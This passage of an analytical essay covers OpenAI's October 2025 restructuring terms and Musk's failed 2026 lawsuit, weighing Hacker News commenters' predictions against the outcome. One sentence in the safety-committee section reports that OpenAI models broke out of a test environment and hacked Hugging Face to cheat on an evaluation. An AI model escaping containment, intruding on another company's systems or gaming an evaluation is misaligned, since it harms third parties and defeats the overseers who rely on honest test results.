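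mrandish argued that progress at the frontier was stalling while costs spiraled, and that who governed OpenAI therefore no longer mattered much. caseyy saw only incremental gains since about 2020, to which orionsbelt replied that one could say the same of a 13-year-old's last five years. The claims of a stall look plainly wrong in late 2026, when AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had stood for a century.

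Commenters also disagreed about the danger of AI. pants2 found it odd that companies could raise billions to build "a digital god", by their own account more powerful than any nuclear weapon, and "nobody bats an eye". modeless replied that plenty of people were concerned, and jimbokun said that most people were alarmed but had no idea how to stop it. When esafak pointed to Europe's AI Act, azinman2 objected that restraint would hand the future to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek unless China held back too. nicce added that satellites had let countries check whether others were keeping nuclear treaties, but nothing comparable existed for AI. Hardly anyone in this exchange connected the danger to the nonprofit's powers, though safety became the one area where the attorneys general insisted that the mission override profit.

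### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring, but they did not formally approve it. OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025. The table compares the result with the two earlier versions, mostly following Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove the directors; veto on safety and security |
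| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity and all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26% of equity, about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| AGI | Nonprofit governs it | No provision | No special right |

Microsoft held roughly 27% after the restructuring, and employees and other investors held 47%. The nonprofit's warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed over caution.

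The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) ties the nonprofit's control to a special class of stock, Class N, rather than to the size of its 26% stake. As long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written consent to issue more Class N stock and, with some exceptions, to create other shares that can vote on directors. In the May thread, blagie had predicted that the nonprofit's control would "stop once more dilution sets in". That would be right in an ordinary company, where each new issue of shares would shrink the nonprofit's 26% and its votes. But *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026), points out that the nonprofit could even sell its entire 26% and still choose the board.

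Dilution does affect the removal of directors. Shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share votes and the nonprofit uses its 26% to oppose a removal, about 90% of the other shares must vote in favor. If new shares reduced the nonprofit's stake to 10%, 74% of the others would be enough. The nonprofit would still appoint the replacements, so blagie's forecast is wrong on the main point.

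The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. Every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter also joined the PBC's board, and the terms required only one more to serve solely on the nonprofit's board within a year. California added annual training on the directors' separate duties, which seems a modest remedy. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. In May, elAhmo had made a similar argument, citing Altman's quick return as proof that the board had no power. paulddraper replied that the directors had plenty of power and could have stuck to their decision. Weissman overlooks the 2023 board's attempt to assert control, but a board that shares nearly all its members with the company is less likely to try again.

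Kolter chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary PBCs have no such rule, and the lack of one in the May plan had been among Not for Private Gain's main objections. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security incident of the kind the committee oversees, in which its models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation.

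These powers cover only "safety and security", which Bracy notes the company's articles do not define. Part of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published as of November 2025. Decisions about lobbying, for example, may fall outside that authority. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI under its new agreement.

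OpenAI must now meet regularly with the attorneys general. It must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a cut in its Class N rights. The nonprofit's board could still end the nonprofit's control without dilution by giving up its Class N stock, though California's attorney general would have those 21 days to respond.

The charity has ended up with far more money than most commenters expected in 2024. The commenter baking came closest, predicting that the nonprofit would exchange its rights for equity and could then keep control or sell the stock for charitable work. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away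 about $41 million that year. In 2026, California Attorney General Bonta's office confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was still investigating OpenAI.

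## The 2026 trial and verdict

Jury selection in Musk's second suit began in federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026, six months after the restructuring he wanted to stop. Three days earlier, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had let Musk drop his fraud claims, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint for trial (Fortune, 2026). One was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given his money on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source, and that OpenAI had broken both. The other was unjust enrichment, or unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Microsoft also faced a claim that it had knowingly helped with the breach. Musk's antitrust claims had to wait for a possible second phase.

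The nine jurors had only an advisory role. They would decide whether anyone was liable, but the judge could reject their finding and would decide any remedy herself. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft all agreed to this, according to *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026).

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, unwind the conversion and order a payment. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) puts the payment at $134 billion, Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) at $150 billion, and Capital Brief at more than $180 billion. The lowest figure is the best documented, because it comes from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who traced that much of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The higher figures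 may reflect later rises in OpenAI's valuation, which Musk's side put at $800 billion.

In 2024 Musk claimed to have donated more than $44 million, but by the trial both sides were using $38 million, which the judge treated as undisputed. That total consists of $12.7 million for office rent, paid until September 2020, and about $25 million in quarterly gifts that ended in 2017. Wazzan's figure was about 3,500 times what Musk had given. It was also about two-thirds of the value of the charity's entire stake in the company, roughly $200 billion at the $800 billion valuation. Other donors had supplied more than two-thirds of the charity's cash, so Wazzan's figure was a very generous estimate of Musk's contribution.

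The HN thread on the verdict, *Elon Musk has lost his lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI*, had 874 points within a day. Commenters argued about where any winnings would have gone. aeternum wrote that Musk had promised during the trial to give them to OpenAI's charity. burkaman corrected this, noting that Musk made the promise in a post on 16 March, before the trial, and that it mentioned charity in general. burkaman also thought the promise was meaningless given Musk's record of not following through.

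burkaman was right about the post but had missed a court filing. Musk had since amended his list of remedies, to which OpenAI (2026) responded on 10 April, and Goldman reports that he wanted the money to go to a charitable trust. Another commenter replied that this was only a proposal for the judge to consider, and that Musk had first asked for the $134 billion himself. From there the thread wandered off to Tesla's finances and whether Musk really means to settle Mars.

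### Brockman's journal

In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing in part that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes private notes that Brockman kept in 2017, which Musk's side called a diary.

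That September, Musk had told his co-founders to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman had assured him that they wanted to continue. After a meeting on 6 November, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

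OpenAI responded with *The truth Elon left out*, which pointed out that Musk himself had discussed moving to a for-profit in 2017. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the journal, because Musk's plans are no evidence that Brockman was sincere when he reassured Musk.

The journal is weaker evidence about what happened later. Brockman was worrying about a conversion that would cut Musk out within months. Sixteen months later, the founders announced a company under the nonprofit's control, and Altman had sent Musk the draft terms. In January 2018, Brockman had promised Musk only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Musk had also made most of his donations by the time Brockman wrote the notes.

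Brockman's notes mattered most to the fraud claim, which required proof that a promise was insincere when made. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read them as evidence of an intent to deceive, but Musk then dropped the claim. To prove breach of trust, Musk had to establish the terms of his gifts, and Brockman's private thoughts are poor evidence of those terms. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, still pressed Brockman at trial about the "morally bankrupt" entry, which could at least damage Brockman's credibility.

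### Three weeks of testimony

Molo repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity". He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. The comparison fits 2019 better than 2025. According to the District Court's January order, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property out of the nonprofit after setting up the capped-profit company. The comparison is still imperfect, because the nonprofit continued to choose the company's directors.

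Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after he had a competing company. Much of the trial was about whom to believe. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, testified about that decision. In closing, Molo told the jurors that OpenAI could not win if they didn't trust Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Attacking Altman's honesty was risky for Musk, because the more reason he'd had to distrust Altman early on, the harder it was to excuse his delay in suing. He had already testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017.

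On HN, granzymes wrote that the evidence showed Musk pursuing AGI at Tesla from 2017, while he was still on OpenAI's board. big_toast went through the defendants' exhibits and was less sure, having "a lot of trouble telling what 'AI' meant" at Tesla in late 2017. In one exhibit, dated 31 January 2018, Musk wrote to Brockman that the only paths he could think of were major expansions of OpenAI and of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Three days later, an aide reported that Musk wanted SpaceX email used for AI matters. Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February.

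These exhibits show that Musk was planning a possible rival while he was still a director, about three weeks before he resigned. They don't show that Tesla was trying to build AGI, since a carmaker working on self-driving has its own use for AI. big_toast's list also includes an exhibit from 1 September 2017 that is awkward for Musk, because it confirms that he had already paused his funding, almost three weeks before he threatened to stop it.

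### The deadline

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Wazzan was an hour into his testimony on damages when the clerk interrupted with the news. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

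The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. The table shows the cut-off dates, counted back from the day he filed. If the harm came before a claim's cut-off, Musk could still win by showing that he hadn't known of it and that a reasonable person in his place would not have suspected it.

| Date | Event |
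|---|---|
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for the capped-profit company; Musk doesn't reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends him the draft announcement; Musk doesn't reply |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
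| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal suit |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not realize how much until the $10 billion deal. He had some evidence for this. Altman had told him in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", although the cap allowed them more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got its residual share. The January order finds no evidence that Altman told him the size of the cap or that the nonprofit had handed over nearly all its assets. According to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), Musk testified at trial that a capped profit did not violate the nonprofit's goal, and that after his public complaint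 in 2020 Altman texted him that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit.

Subburam's article also appeared on HN, where it got one point and no comments. It came from a legal-AI business that had used its own tool to draft a motion for each side and found both motions strong. This result promotes the tool well but does little to help readers decide which side was right.

Musk's 2020 post is the hardest thing for him to explain. The limitations period began once he knew enough to make a reasonable person suspicious, even if he didn't know every detail, and someone who thinks Microsoft has captured his charity is already suspicious. He wrote the post almost eleven months before the first cut-off. The best evidence that OpenAI had stripped the charity was the transfer of staff and technology after March 2019, but the more Musk relied on that transfer, the later his suit looked.

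granzymes guessed that the jurors had found the 2019 and 2021 Microsoft deals too similar to the 2023 one, so that Musk could have brought the same suit years earlier. The terms in the January order mostly support this. Microsoft could collect up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion. Per dollar, the 2023 cap was the same as the 2021 cap and tighter than the 2019 one. Musk's lawyers argued that the 2023 deal removed the cap. In fact it kept a cap, but one that would grow by 20% a year, so they had a point about where it was heading.

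But the guess is weaker for 2021 than for 2019, because the order doesn't record that anyone told Musk about the second investment. It remains a guess because, as granzymes acknowledged, the jurors only answered yes-or-no questions. Capital Brief reports a finding that Musk knew as far back as 2021, and FindLaw reports a finding that he knew before then, but the jurors didn't have to agree on a year to reach their verdict.

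Musk may have made things worse by withdrawing his first suit, filed on 29 February 2024. Three years before that date is almost exactly the start of March 2021, the month of Microsoft's second investment. He gave up five months by suing again in August, but those months would have helped him only if the jurors were willing to overlook what he knew in 2019 and 2020.

### Whether there was a trust at all

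granzymes would have ruled against Musk on everything else as well. Musk "clearly never created a charitable trust", the commenter wrote, because he gave money for OpenAI's general use, and OpenAI had spent it all by 2020, before the alleged breach in 2023.

The legal rule is right, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. However, "clearly" is too strong, because she found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached his two terms and rejected the idea that a donor's terms must go beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though research is already the hospital's purpose. The point about spending is also incomplete, because the money had paid for research and a court would have had to decide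 whether a trust extended to the resulting technology.

Her order also gave donors broader standing to sue than most HN commenters had expected in 2024, when neilv raised the question. OpenAI argued that only others, such as the attorney general, could enforce a trust, and that Musk had given up any interest by donating through intermediaries. These were mostly donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and then pass it on at the donor's suggestion. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it, even if the donor used an intermediary. The trial was to decide whether Musk had created such a trust, but the jury stopped before reaching that question.

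### "A calendar technicality"

On the verdict form, the jury answered questions only about the statute of limitations, The Decoder (2026) reported. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, still called the verdict substantive and wrongly told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk was right that the case had ended on what he called "a calendar technicality", but he was wrong to add that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, because neither the jury nor the judge had ruled on that.

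Musk also complained of "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A ruling that one donor sued too late doesn't permit looting, and the January order, though not binding on other courts, helps donors who sue in time. But the complaint does reflect a real problem, which is that a charity can convert in small steps and reassure its donors at each one until it is too late for them to sue. The attorney general is the main protection against this, and California law gives that office ten years to bring such a case.

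Musk accused Gonzalez Rogers of using the jury "as a fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, although he had agreed to an advisory jury. On HN, granzymes called a successful appeal "vanishingly unlikely" because appeals courts defer heavily to juries on questions of fact. That reason is slightly wrong, because the judge's finding is the one that counts when the jury is advisory. Under the federal rules, an appeals court can overturn her finding only if it is clearly erroneous. That test is still hard to meet, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Musk would have a better chance arguing that she got the law wrong, for instance on when the time limit for suing starts, because an appeals court decides legal questions afresh.

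Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has filed. A party can normally appeal only after final judgment, and part of the case was still open that summer. On 1 July, MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed an Alabama judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the antitrust claims and any others without a final judgment. Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims. They doubted he would succeed because the judge was skeptical. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) quoted her as saying after the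 trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".
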